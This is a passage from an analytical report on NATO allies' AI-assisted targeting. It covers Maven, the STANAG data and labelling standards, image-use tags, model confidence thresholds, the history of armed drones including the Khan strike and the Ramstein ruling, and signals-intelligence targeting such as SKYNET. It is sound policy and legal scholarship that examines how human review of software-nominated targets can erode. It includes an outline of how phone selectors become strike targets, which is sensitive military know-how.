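Standards also change slowly. Committees must review each one at least every five years, and a major revision must be ratified again. There is a fast track for urgent needs, but a single objection can stop it. Maven's developers work much faster, in cycles of days to weeks, according to Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, chief of AI at NATO's Task Force Maven, in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. A rule that refers to a particular score could be out of date before the last ally ratified it. NATO also has a non-binding form, the standardization recommendation, but the directive limits it to equipment and to subjects unrelated to interoperability, so Ally A couldn't use it for a rule about how officers review targets.

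### Federated Mission Networking

Under Federated Mission Networking, each country keeps its own network and software in an operation, and NATO specifies what these systems must have in common to exchange messages, maps and other data. The reference article *Federated Mission Networking* lists 40 members: the 32 allies, seven other countries and NATO's command structure. Lubecke traces the arrangement to Afghanistan, where the allies struggled to connect their systems, and describes progress since then as incremental and hard.

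NATO issues the specifications in numbered releases called spirals. The technical profile for Spiral 5, reproduced in NATO's *User Applications*, includes both ordinary internet standards, such as JSON for structured data, and NATO's own standards for labelling information. One reason France gave for building Arcadia was that Maven had not fully adopted these specifications.

In a strategy for its digital services, NATO (2026) advises allies to follow its principles in their own systems, but makes those principles mandatory for any country that joins certain federated networks. The tightening prediction relies on this kind of entry condition. If the specifications included a rule on evidence, a country would have to accept that rule to connect.

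The specifications mostly cover how systems connect, however. When Ally B sends a target to Ally A's headquarters, a common format puts it in the right place on A's map, with a symbol A's staff recognise. They cannot tell from the symbol that a captain approved the target in 90 seconds, and they might trust it more than if it had arrived in an untidy email. A field for review time and the approver's rank would give them this information, but B would have to agree to fill it in.

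### STANAG 4586: sharing control of a drone

Drone makers used to supply a separate ground station with each type of aircraft, so one country's crew could not easily operate another's. STANAG 4586 divides the ground station into two parts. One is a common core, which the operator uses. The other is a module specific to the aircraft, which translates the core's standard messages into commands that the particular drone can follow. The standard defines five levels of access:

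| Level | What the other country's operator can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's pictures or data through another station or network |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control the camera or other sensor as well |
| 4 | Fly the drone, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Do everything, including launch and recovery |

At level 2, Ally B's captain would have seen the men unloading sacks from the warehouse lorries. At level 3, he could have turned the camera to the loading door for a better look. The drone's owner still decides which level each partner gets, and when. The standard also has no rule about what an operator must look for before a strike, or for how long. It lets an ally without its own drone check a target carefully, but it also lets that ally find targets faster.

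Governments can share drone software in other ways, and the choice affects who makes the rules. The European Council on Foreign Relations article *NATO's digital arsenal* describes the Government Reference Architecture, American software intended to run drones from many manufacturers. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates, and European manufacturers said they could not see substantial parts of the code. Allies ratify the text of a STANAG and can enter reservations to it, but if they adopted the American software as it stood, they could not verify everything it does on their aircraft or freely adapt it.

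### Sharing surveillance images

NATO's imagery standards include STANAG 4545 for still images, STANAG 4609 for video, and STANAG 4559, which lets users search another country's library of intelligence products. Together they set how a file is organised and what information accompanies the picture, such as the time, place and security classification. Without this information, a picture of a lorry park is nearly useless to a foreign analyst, who may not know where it is or whether the lorries left last week.

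Suppose the captain searches the shared library for the warehouse and finds three images, taken 20 minutes, six hours and nine days ago. He can rely on the dates being in the expected place, but no imagery standard forbids him to approve the strike based on the nine-day-old image. The formats also don't determine whether a lorry with a canvas cover counts as a military vehicle, because each country's analysts use their own categories.

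A shared library also contains only what its members put in it. In *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026), Martin Zuber and Trey Herr point out that NATO has no intelligence agency of its own and relies on 32 national systems, each deciding what to share and with whom. They want NATO to require common rules for tagging and sharing data in all new cloud services by 2029. This would standardise how allies share images but would not oblige them to share any. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud services to NATO, supported the paper, which was written for the Atlantic Council think tank.

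### Confidentiality labels

STANAG 4774 defines labels that software can read and that show who may see a piece of data, as a stamp does on a paper file. Isode (2026), which sells messaging software to armed forces, reproduces a label made for the 2025 CWIX exercise. The label marks a message as secret and releasable to Australia, and gives a creation date in April 2025 and a review date in April 2034.

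A second standard, STANAG 4778, attaches the label to the data. According to NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism*, it is meant to do this consistently throughout the life of the data, so that partners can trust the label. The binding can include a digital signature, which shows whether anyone has altered the message or swapped its label since the sender signed it. Different parts of one document can carry different labels. A server compares the label with the recipient's security clearance and delivers the message only if they match.

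The software can also prevent mistakes. In Isode's messaging program, when a sender chooses "secret", some countries are greyed out on the release list because the exercise's rules do not let them receive secret material.

Each alliance, country or exercise still writes its own policy defining the available markings and who qualifies for them. When data move from one policy to another, software has to translate the label, and the receiving policy may have no exact equivalent. NATO has also been slow to put the standard into use. STANAG 4774 dates from 2017 and was in the Spiral 5 profile by December 2022, but in June 2026 the alliance's technology agency was seeking a commercial product that it could adapt to provide basic labelling for federated networks (NCIA tender notice, *Data Centric Security Milestone 1*, 2026). Many of Isode's own products did not yet support the labels.

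Like Britain's "handling caveats", the labels in these examples govern who may see the data. A rule about purpose needs something more.

### An image tagged "not for targeting"

Lubecke gave the example of a country that gives NATO a commercial satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. He can then add a tag to the image's metadata that keeps the image out of Maven's targeting workflows, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore".

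A company would sell the image to an ally, perhaps under a licence that excludes targeting, and the ally would pass it to NATO with that condition attached. NATO staff responsible for the data would turn the condition into a tag. Lubecke says that protections of this kind stay cryptographically bound to the data as they move between systems. An officer planning evacuation routes in Maven would then see the image, but an officer reviewing targets would not. In its data strategy, NATO likewise promises to protect shared data at source under rules that the originator defines.

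This is the clearest public example of a national restriction working inside allied targeting software. But Lubecke helps run the programme and was explaining what he can do. He gave no figures for how many images carry the tag or how often it had kept an image out.

He also spoke only of the image, but analysts and software draw conclusions from images, and those conclusions are separate data. Suppose the tagged picture shows lorries at the warehouse. On Monday, a detection model processes the picture, and its result raises the warehouse's score from 60 to 78 per cent. On Tuesday, an analyst mentions "regular night deliveries" in a report. On Wednesday, the owner notices the missing condition and NATO adds the tag. The picture disappears from the targeting workflow, but the score and the sentence in the report may remain, and the captain who reads them will not know where they came from.

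NATO could deal with this in at least three ways:

- **Copy the tag to everything that used the image.** No conclusion escapes, but one tagged picture could then block a target that four other sources support.
- **Recalculate without the image.** The warehouse would fall back to 60 per cent. If officers see only targets above 70, it would drop off their list. The system would need a record of every source behind every score, and it could not easily remove what an analyst remembers.
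- **Leave existing conclusions alone.** Staff lose no work, but the owner's condition then restricts only the picture itself.

The problem is harder still if engineers have already used the image to train a detection model, because removing the file will not undo the image's effect on the model's later scores.

The tag may also hide evidence that would prevent a strike. If the same image shows children in the yard behind the warehouse, the officer deciding on the attack can't see them, even though the owner wanted to keep its picture out of attacks. A better rule would let staff consult the image to look for civilians but forbid them to use it to nominate a target. A government that attaches the condition should ask which of these rules will apply.

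Commercial images will probably become more common in NATO, which will need reliable ways to keep the sellers' conditions attached to them. In November, NATO and the US Space Force launched a marketplace for commercial space data to speed up buying and adoption (NATO, 2026). Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, had complained earlier that commercial data entered the alliance's intelligence systems mostly through "exceptions and workarounds".

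### Two models, two contradictory reports

Lynch made that complaint at a conference in Denver, where he also described a problem that labels cannot solve. In his hypothetical, reported in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, two NATO members each have an AI model trained on their own national images, labelled in their own national way. They give the same NATO commander contradictory reports, and the commander has to decide which to use.

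Confidence scores from different models can be hard to compare, as an invented example shows. One model reports a military supply convoy with 85 per cent confidence, and another reports civilian lorries with 70 per cent confidence. Suppose that, in tests on images with known contents, the first model was right 62 times in 100 when it gave a score of 85, and the second was right 74 times in 100 when it gave a score of 70. A commander should then put more weight on the second report, but one in a hurry might choose the higher score.

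The models' reports on the lorries may differ only because the two countries define a military lorry differently. If the first country's analysts label any covered lorry near the front as military, and the second country's analysts do so only if they see weapons or unit markings, each report could be correct by its own definition. The commander would be choosing between definitions without knowing it, and her choice affects whom she may attack.

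Lynch said allies needed agreed standards for three things, which would help her in different ways.

| Standard | What it could record | How it would help the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Training and documentation | The images used, who labelled them, the definitions, and test results by terrain and season | She learns that one model counts every covered lorry as military |
| Attribution | The model, its version, the country that ran it and the images it examined | She can ask the right staff, and see whether both reports rest on one satellite pass |
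| Confidence thresholds for each use | The tested accuracy needed for each decision | A doubtful report might justify sending a drone but not a missile |

The same records also matter when reports agree. Two models trained on the same commercial collection may repeat the same error, such as mistaking grain lorries for ammunition lorries. A commander who requires two independent sources would then have only one. To apply its rule in the warehouse case, Ally A needs to know whether the models share training data.

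Confidence thresholds will be the hardest to negotiate, because they come closest to the use of force. If NATO agreed on 80 per cent as the minimum for nominating a vehicle as a target, an ally that used 60 would have to tighten its practice. An ally that used 90 could keep its threshold, but its officers would miss targets that their partners were striking, and the NATO figure would give them a respectable reason to lower it. A common minimum can therefore loosen the practice of the most careful ally while restricting the least careful. NATO could reduce this loosening by publishing the figure as a floor and recording each country's own higher figure beside it.

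Other officials and researchers agree that such standards are missing. NATO approved a public framework for data quality in August 2025 (NATO, 2025), but Lynch was still asking for common documentation of AI models afterwards. He expected allies to settle within three years whether agreed rules or the technology would come first. Daniel Kliman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank in Washington, finds that the United States and its allies have no basic standard for military AI and that their views on its role in targeting have diverged. His *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (Kliman, 2026) recommends starting with less contentious uses, such as logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data.

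That is sensible diplomacy, but software finds most targets by processing surveillance data. Both reports in Lynch's hypothetical are surveillance products. If allies treat this work as routine and leave "targeting" for later, they may settle the important questions about evidence in a technical committee whose members think they are discussing only file processing, so lawyers should be in that committee from the start.

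### The Data and AI Review Board

NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put its six principles for the responsible use of AI into practice. Each member country nominates one expert, who may come from government, universities, business or civil society. Under its terms, published by NATO, the board is to produce practical guides and a certification standard for responsible AI.

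The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the standard and expected to finish it by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It is unclear whether NATO ever issued the standard. By late 2026 Maven was in full operation, so any certification would have to deal with software that thousands of staff already use.

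The standard would bind NATO's own bodies once issued, and project leaders in those bodies must also periodically assess their projects against the principles. Member states may choose whether to use the board's work. NATO's copy of Maven would therefore need to comply, while Poland's version and France's Arcadia would not unless their governments chose to certify them. The requirement would not cover most of the forces that carry out strikes, because NATO depends on its members for nearly all of its weapons.

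NATO also planned the certification standard as a "process standard", one that covers how teams develop and manage a system. A certificate could show that a team documented its training data and tested for errors, which would meet part of Lynch's request, but not that a particular score justifies a particular strike. The board's terms also require it to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, but it is an unlikely source of such barriers because it has no power over national forces.

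### What software can enforce

Lubecke makes a strong argument for building rules into data. Tired officers can forget an instruction, but a filter works the same way for everyone. If 500 restricted images reached a headquarters each day and officers overlooked the restriction on two per cent of them, ten images a day would feed into targeting against their owners' wishes. A filter that read the tags correctly would stop all ten.

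The filter moves the risk to the people who write the tags. If they miss one image in a hundred, five a day still get through. Officers may be less likely to notice those five because they have learned to assume that anything on the screen is allowed. Software should show the source and its licence even for images it does not flag. Central control has a similar weakness. Colonel David of Task Force Maven says NATO controls every update to its version, so a single update can protect every user at once or, if careless, remove that protection for all of them.

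Control over software and data has held back strikes in practice. According to ECFR's article, Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine could not at first use them against targets inside Russia. The missiles depended on mission-planning software and data that fell under American export rules, so Washington had to approve such strikes. The restriction reflected Washington's view of acceptable force, and would have done so whether that view was cautious or reckless.

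Restrictions of this sort suit rules with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether someone may see an image or whether it may enter a workflow, but proportionality has no such answer. A program can refuse to send a strike order until someone has entered an estimate of civilian deaths, but it cannot determine whether that person thought about the number. It can also require them to open the latest image and can record how long they viewed it. Allies could agree on both requirements, which would make shallow review easier to detect.

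NATO standards regulate some judgement as well as speed and format. The alliance's targeting doctrine, which allies adopted through the same system as the technical standards, requires staff to validate targets and record their reasons. The drone, imagery and labelling standards regulate only speed and format, and none sets a minimum level of review. That fits the priorities of Maven's managers. In the interview in which he explained the tag, Lubecke said that machines must pass data straight to other machines and that "the human can only get involved when they have to". Allies could use the same standards system to add a rule on targets nominated by software.

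Data formats also affect judgement, even when they contain no rules about it. Link 16, NATO's long-established data link, mostly carries objects that a radar system has already identified, because computers in the 1990s could not have handled the raw signals. A system discards echoes that it can't confidently identify, so its partners never see them. ECFR's article presents the targets that allies miss this way as a drawback. The filtering can also reduce caution, because an officer who receives only the finished identification has no way to question it.

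Some governments have good reason to keep judgements about doubt and acceptable harm out of common standards. Allies have different legal obligations, and a single rule would probably end up close to what the United States would accept. A strict country may protect civilians better with its own rule and a reliable way to attach conditions to its data than with a weak common rule, but only while its partners need that data.

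## Armed drones: an earlier case of allied diffusion

American allies acquired armed drones well before targeting software, through purchases, leases, shared training and mixed crews, so their record can test the predictions of loosening, tightening and divergence. Divergence fits best, since allies acquired similar aircraft but mostly kept their own rules. However, Britain moved some way towards American practice, and some governments that did not kill suspects themselves helped the United States kill them.

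An armed drone is a remotely piloted aircraft that can watch a place for many hours and fire missiles at it. *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, uses "targeted killing" to mean a state's premeditated killing of specific terrorist suspects outside areas of armed conflict. Targeted killing does not require a drone, since a state can also use a jet or a team of commandos. Drone crews also fight in ordinary battles, for example by firing at a mortar team that is shelling a patrol.

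### Five countries acquire the machine

Britain was the first ally to adopt American armed drones. Royal Air Force personnel flew Predators in a combined unit in Nevada from 2004, and Britain received its own Reapers, a larger American type, in 2007. In 2011 British crews embedded with the US Air Force flew its armed drones over Libya. Embedding brings allies into very close contact, because pilots learn the partner squadron's checks and habits by working in it every day. French crews also trained in the United States, and German crews trained in Israel.

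| Country | Aircraft | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | American Reapers from 2007, ten in all | First strike in 2008 |
| Italy | American Predators from the mid-2000s, then Reapers | US approval to arm them in 2015 |
| France | American Reapers, ordered in 2013 | Decision in 2017, first strike in 2019 |
| Netherlands | Four American Reapers, ordered in 2018 | Decision in 2023 |
| Germany | Israeli Herons, leased from 2010, then five larger Heron TPs, leased from 2018 | Approval in 2022 |

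Every government in the table except Britain's first acquired the drones for surveillance and decided whether to arm them years later. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains little of the delay, since all of them could afford missiles. Italy had to wait for US permission, and in Germany the obstacle was political. Neither the aircraft nor NATO's drone-control standard, STANAG 4586, determined whom crews could attack, so targeting practices had to spread separately.

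The practice of killing by drone away from the battlefield spread much less. The Joint Committee cites the journalist Chris Woods, who wrote in 2015 that only Israel and the United States had claimed a right to do this, and another commentator who thought Pakistan had killed its own citizens this way. France has killed named jihadist leaders, including the head of Islamic State's Sahel branch in 2021, but as part of a military campaign in the region. Italy, the Netherlands and Germany are not known to have killed anyone by drone away from the battlefield.

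More often, allies helped with American operations. Britain let American aircraft use its airbases to strike a training camp in Libya. Italy agreed in 2016 to let armed American drones fly defensive missions from Sigonella, in Sicily, if it approved each one. This is the kind of national caveat that the tightening prediction relies on. Germany hosted a relay station, and some allies shared location data.

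### Britain kills Reyaad Khan

Reyaad Khan was a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had appeared in an Islamic State recruitment video. On 21 August 2015 an RAF Reaper fired a Hellfire missile at the vehicle he was travelling in near Raqqa, in Syria. The strike killed him, another Briton and a Belgian. The House of Commons had voted in September 2014 for air strikes in Iraq, but its resolution expressly did not endorse strikes in Syria.

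The prime minister, David Cameron, told the Commons on 7 September that Khan had been directing plots against Britain, that nobody else could stop him and that the Attorney General had found a clear legal basis in self-defence. He called the strike "a new departure" and said it was not part of the coalition's campaign in Syria. On the same day Britain's ambassador to the United Nations wrote that Britain had carried out the strike in collective self-defence of Iraq, which would have made it an ordinary act in a war Britain was already fighting.

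The Joint Committee spent months trying to determine which account was right. It eventually accepted that the strike that killed Khan was part of the wider armed conflict in Iraq and Syria, and so was not a killing outside war. But the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, confirmed that the Government was willing to use lethal force outside armed conflict, for example in Libya, as a last resort against someone planning an imminent attack on Britain. The Government said that it had no "targeted killing" policy, but the committee thought it clearly had a policy of using lethal force in this way, whatever ministers called it.

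Whether such a strike is lawful can therefore depend on which law governs it. In war, an army may generally attack an enemy fighter because he is a fighter, even when he is doing nothing dangerous. Human rights law allows a state to kill only when absolutely necessary to stop a real and immediate threat to life. The Government argued that following the law of war was enough everywhere. The committee replied that the law of war does not apply outside a war, and that human rights law would hardly restrict ministers, since it would require them to act in the Government's own example of a last-resort strike. The committee also worried that if ministers read the word "imminent" loosely, they could treat any member of Islamic State anywhere as a legitimate target.

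Britain did not adopt the American legal theory. Washington held that it was in a global armed conflict with Islamic State, while Fallon said Britain was at war with the group only in Iraq and Syria. A member of the group in Libya who was not planning a specific attack would therefore be a lawful target for an American crew but, on the British view, probably not for a British one. The difference matters much less when Britain helps with American strikes. American drones killed two Britons, Junaid Hussain three days after Khan died and Mohammed Emwazi in November. Cameron said British agencies had worked "hand in glove" with the Americans on the Emwazi strike. The committee asked how the Government satisfied itself that countries receiving its intelligence had a lawful policy, and got no answer.

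A second inquiry, by the Intelligence and Security Committee (2017), had access to secret material. It called the strike exceptional, the first British lethal drone strike on a terrorist target "outside of participation in a military campaign". That description is in tension with the Joint Committee's conclusion, and the two were never reconciled. According to the Associated Press (2017), the Intelligence and Security Committee's chairman, Dominic Grieve, said the intelligence left no doubt that Khan posed a very serious threat, but he found it "profoundly disappointing" that ministers had withheld documents about their decision. The committee had also wanted to examine the other strikes on Britons, but the prime minister confined it to the threat from Khan, according to the campaign group Rights and Security International in *Intelligence and security committee 'profoundly' disappointed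 with government's lack of transparency*.

This loosened the limits on whom Britain may strike, but it is harder to show that the alliance caused the change. Cameron justified the strike by citing plots against Britain, not American precedent, which points to the threat as the cause. British crews had also flown beside Americans for a decade without any British government claiming the power to carry out such strikes. Acharya's concept of localization describes the result rather well. Ministers took a version of the American practice and attached it to the existing right of self-defence and to an existing exception that let them use force in an emergency and explain themselves to the Commons afterwards.

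### Germany agrees, with conditions

Germany leased unarmed Heron drones for Afghanistan in 2010 and debated whether to arm its drones for the next twelve years. The Heron TP, leased in 2018, could carry missiles, but the lease did not include them. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then the junior party in government, refused to arm it. Their co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans said the line between defending soldiers and killing by joystick was very thin.

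The next coalition, led by the Social Democrats, set out its terms for armed drones in the government programme of November 2021. The parties said the drones could help protect German soldiers on missions abroad, and that they would allow the purchase under "binding and transparent" conditions. They said international law would apply to the drones' use, and they rejected extrajudicial killings, including by drone. Parliamentary committees approved 140 missiles on those terms in April 2022. Under German law, the Bundestag must also authorise any armed deployment abroad.

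The parties agreed to this three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion can't explain the decision in principle, though it probably made the final vote easier. Germany took an Israeli aircraft but expressly refused a practice for which Israel was well known, so it did not simply copy an ally.

The conditions limit the purpose of a strike and the kind of person it may target. The coalition's text did not specify how long an officer must look at the target or how many civilian deaths are too many. The word "extrajudicial" also leaves room for argument, because the United States regards its own strikes as lawful acts of war and would not call them extrajudicial. A future German government could adopt the American reading without changing the text. For now the condition binds German crews but does not apply to what the Americans do from German soil.

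### The Ramstein ruling

Because the Earth is curved, a single satellite cannot carry signals between a pilot in the United States and a drone over Yemen. The US Air Force solved this with a relay station at Ramstein, its base in south-western Germany. It told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that it planned to build the station, and the ministry replied that it had no objection.

On 29 August 2012 an American strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed a cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaeda. Relatives sued Germany in 2014, and a court in Cologne dismissed the case. In 2019 the higher court in Münster partly reversed that ruling and ordered the German government to ensure that the United States used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in accordance with international law (German Practice in International Law's *Federal Administrative Court rules that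 the United States may continue to use* (2021)). The Federal Administrative Court overturned the order in November 2020, and the relatives took the case to the Constitutional Court.

That court ruled on 15 July 2025. A case note from a German law-tutoring firm, Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), quotes the main passages. Germany has a general task of protecting basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even when the events are abroad. Nobody can sue on the strength of that task alone. It becomes a duty that a person can enforce, whatever his nationality and wherever he lives, if both of these hold:

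- German authorities have made a specific contribution, of some weight, to the danger.
- There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically break the rules that protect life. Isolated breaches are not enough, and the signs must be weighty.

The judges leaned towards the relatives on Germany's contribution. They thought the relay station could give Germany a special responsibility because it stood on German soil, served these missions and was known to the government. *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case* (Jones, 2025) reports instead that the court found no sufficient link, but the quoted paragraphs show that the case failed on whether there was a danger of systematic breaches.

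The judges considered whom the United States counts as a lawful target. Washington includes people who belong to an armed group, either formally or through the job they do in it, because they share its hostile purpose. The Red Cross takes a narrower view, under which a person must in principle be taking a direct part in hostilities. The court did not decide which view was right. It found the American view defensible, so the German government was entitled to consider it defensible. The court also found that the number of civilian deaths could not by itself prove a systematic breach. Ermert, in *Ramstein landmark ruling*, cites a New America Foundation estimate of up to 1,800 people killed in the Yemen drone war, up to 150 of them civilians.

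Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, a review in a German law journal, stress that the judges left the government a lot of room. Courts must give weight to its legal opinion on foreign and security matters as long as that opinion is tenable. Ermert quotes the judges on the "fundamental trust between allies in the legality of each other's actions", which survives a difference of legal opinion if the ally's view is tenable. This is a generous rule for legal interoperability, because an ally may act on a looser reading of the law and its host need not object until that reading becomes untenable or the breaches become systematic.

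The judges also left open whether Germany had done enough by asking for assurances. According to the German defence ministry, the United States had repeatedly promised that nobody launched, controlled or commanded drones from Germany. The United States could keep that promise even if every signal passed through Ramstein.

The ruling could still restrain a partner whose breaches were plain, but an early test failed in February 2026, when the court refused to hear a Palestinian's complaint about German exports of tank parts to Israel. Frau and Brunner read that decision as confirming the Ramstein approach, though they were surprised that the judges invoked Germany's reliability as an ally, because Israel is not a treaty ally. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), by two lawyers at the organisation that supported both cases, is much more critical. It argues that the judges treated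 the existence of export rules as proof of protection and so never applied the new test to Gaza. The lawyers are partisans, but they are right that a duty nobody can bring before a court will not change a government's behaviour.

The 2019 Münster order is the most important test of whether allies can tighten norms for the use of force. It would have made American access to a badly needed relay conditional on the legal view of Germany, a strict ally. The German government challenged the order and won.

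### The 2016 declaration on exports

In October 2016 the United States tried to set common rules by publishing a one-page declaration on exporting and using armed drones. Its five general principles were in line with the export policy the United States had adopted the year before (Defense News, in *White House rolls out armed drone declaration*). Britain, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were among the signatories. Jensen (2016), in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, counted 44 countries at first and 48 by the end of the month, and noted that Israel, China, France and the United Arab Emirates had not signed. The count later reached 53.

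The 53 states that joined were a little over a quarter of the world's total, not far short of the third at which norms tend to tip in the norm life cycle model. But two of the main sellers, which Finnemore and Sikkink would call critical states, had stayed out. The text was also thin. According to the law site Just Security, some commentators complained that it fell below the standards the United States already applied to itself. A writer for Lawfare predicted in 2016 that it would do little to slow the spread of armed drones and might mainly hurt American exporters.

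AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016) reported that the State Department had promised meetings in spring 2017 to work out specific standards. In September 2017, 19 campaign groups were still asking for clear commitments and a way to review whether states kept them, in a statement published by Amnesty International (2017). No agreed standards appear to have followed, and the United States loosened its own export rules in 2018 and again in 2020. Most of the governments in the table had signed a declaration of principle, but it is hard to find a strike, sale or refusal that it changed.

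### Did targeted killing become an accepted norm?

The case that European states adopted the American position, or were moving towards it, begins with Britain. Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law whom the Joint Committee quotes, suggested that on one reading the Khan strike was "a sea-change in the UK's legal position" that brought it into line with American claims no European state had formally embraced. Afterwards, Fallon confirmed the policy and British bases were used for the Libya strikes. Germany's Constitutional Court remarked that lawyers increasingly accept attacks on an armed group's fighters when they are not fighting. Governments also passed up chances to object. When the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, proposed guidelines on lethal force outside armed conflict, the committee representing its member governments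 rejected the idea. This fits Bode and Huelss's argument that repeated strikes can shape conduct without becoming law.

Sceptics also have good evidence, much of it in what governments have said. Britain denied having a targeted killing policy, presented Khan's death as self-defence and told Parliament about it. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a government that tries this hard to avoid a label is aware of a norm against the practice. Germany's coalition rejected extrajudicial killing in writing, and Britain did not accept the idea of a worldwide war. The Ramstein ruling concerned a war in Yemen, where the German government had assumed that the Americans were helping the Yemeni authorities at their request, so it settles little about killing a suspect in a country at peace.

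The sceptics seem closer to the truth about killing outside war, since only one of the five allies claimed that power, and it described the power as an exception. The other side has a stronger case about what counts as war and who counts as a fighter. European governments and a European court have come to tolerate broad American definitions of both without adopting them, and a partner that tolerates a practice may also supply bases, relays or intelligence for it. But silence is poor evidence of approval, because a government may stay quiet when it needs the ally for something else.

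### Drones on the five measures

Allies differed most on whom they may strike. Britain expanded its permitted targets to include suspects outside a war zone who threaten an imminent attack, while Germany ruled out extrajudicial killing.

The Khan strike went through far stricter review than anything in the debate about targeting software. Ministers, with legal advice from the Attorney General, decided whether to strike one man whom the intelligence agencies had studied. The Joint Committee still complained that nobody outside the Government could tell when a minister had to be involved, or whether anyone rechecked an old authorisation before a strike.

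There is less to report on civilian harm. Neither the British policy nor the German terms included a figure for it, and the Ramstein judges refused to treat a death toll as decisive.

Disclosure was better than is usual for militaries, but incomplete. Cameron told the Commons 17 days after the strike, on its first day back from the summer recess. Two committees investigated, but ministers decided which papers one of the committees could read.

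Parliament took twenty months to finish examining a single strike. It could not give the same attention to hundreds of strikes a day.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Arming a drone requires a separate decision, and German politicians debated it for twelve years and wrote down conditions. Targeting software can take on a new use without such a decision. A ministry can buy Maven to track fuel lorries, and after an update an officer can begin using it to nominate targets, with no vote and no missile contract for a journalist to notice.

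An ally could also acquire the aircraft without adopting the targeting practice. Germany could do this because the Heron does not choose targets, and its crew receives a target that somebody else has chosen. Software that ranks targets does part of the choosing, so an ally that imports it also imports some of the practice, especially with a system like Lavender. The drone record therefore probably overstates how easily allies will keep their own rules for software.

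AI targeting software also differs from drones in scale. Ten Reapers can cover only a limited number of places at once, and each needs a crew. Software removes the shortage that kept British strikes on named suspects rare enough for a prime minister to explain one in person.

Outsiders could at least count armed drones and locate the relay at Ramstein, which gave the Yemeni claimants a site on German soil to point to. A shared targeting database may be stored on servers in several countries, and a claimant would first have to find out that a relative's name had passed through one of them. Even when a weapon leaves wreckage, it is hard to tell what role a person played in the strike. Bode recalls the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that explodes on its target. UN investigators reported in 2021 that it had attacked militias in Libya without human control. The manufacturer, which had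 earlier advertised an autonomous mode, answered that an operator performs every mission. If investigators who have the weapon's fragments can't establish who chose the target, it will be even harder for the relatives of someone killed on the basis of a score.

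## Signals intelligence and the limits allies put on its use

A government that would never bomb a suspect may still give an ally the phone number used to target him with a drone. Allies were sharing intercepted communications for targeting long before NATO bought Maven, and several later tried to control how their partners used the information. These attempts are a test of the tightening prediction, that an ally supplying something essential can impose its own limits on the joint work.

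Signals intelligence is information taken from other people's electronic signals, such as phone calls, radio traffic and radar. It includes both what callers said and metadata, the record of who called whom, when, and through which mast. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence for the United States. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in a 2014 debate, "We kill people based on metadata." He was contrasting foreign targets with Americans, whose phone records he said the NSA did not use that way.

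### From a phone to a target

Agencies call any identifier they can search for, such as a phone number or the code on a SIM card, a "selector". A selector becomes a target roughly like this:

1. An agency collects call records in bulk, from phone companies or by interception.
2. Analysts or software look for suspicious behaviour, such as regular contact with a known militant.
3. Analysts "task" a promising selector, which means that collection systems follow it and report what it does.
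4. Staff get a precise position. A rural mast can serve many square kilometres, so they may send an aircraft with a receiver that picks up the phone itself.
5. A drone watches the place, and staff try to confirm that the person holding the phone is the one they want.

The fifth step catches the most dangerous mistakes, because people lend and sell their phones. A former American drone operator told reporters in 2014 that some Taliban leaders put their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and drew new ones at random before leaving. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, summarised reports from that period that software had replaced human informants in deciding where drones struck next. Informants can also be wrong or lie, but they can identify a person by face.

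### Who controls a shared intercept

The Five Eyes partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exchange signals intelligence more freely than any other group of states. Germany, the Netherlands and other NATO members deal with the NSA through narrower arrangements.

Under a rule called originator control, a service that receives intelligence must ask the service that produced it before sharing it or using it for a new purpose. The producer marks each item with the countries that may see it, and can bar all foreign access or withhold intelligence on a particular subject. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* compares the system to pipes and valves that officials open and close every day without anyone seeing it as a dispute.

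In British practice, staff also need permission, known as "action on", from the agency that produced an intercept before they act on it, for example by bombing the house it came from. The requirement is meant to keep the interception secret, since militants whose house is bombed an hour after they make a call will stop using their phones. But the agency can also use this power to refuse a strike it thinks unlawful.

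These rules depend mainly on trust. A producer has no right to search its partner's files, and a tip is hard to take back. Suppose Britain reports a boat's position on condition that nobody uses it for an attack. An American aircraft flies to the area, finds the boat on its own radar and tracks it. The staff who approve a strike can truthfully say that their evidence is American, although the aircraft would not have searched there without the British report. A tag in the report's metadata, like the one NATO's Maven team can attach to an image, would not carry over to the data the aircraft collects.

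### SKYNET

In June 2012 NSA analysts prepared slides on a programme that used machine learning to look for al-Qaeda couriers among Pakistani phone users. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, which were published in 2015. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) describes a search of about 55 million selectors, or phone identifiers, which probably belonged to a smaller number of people.

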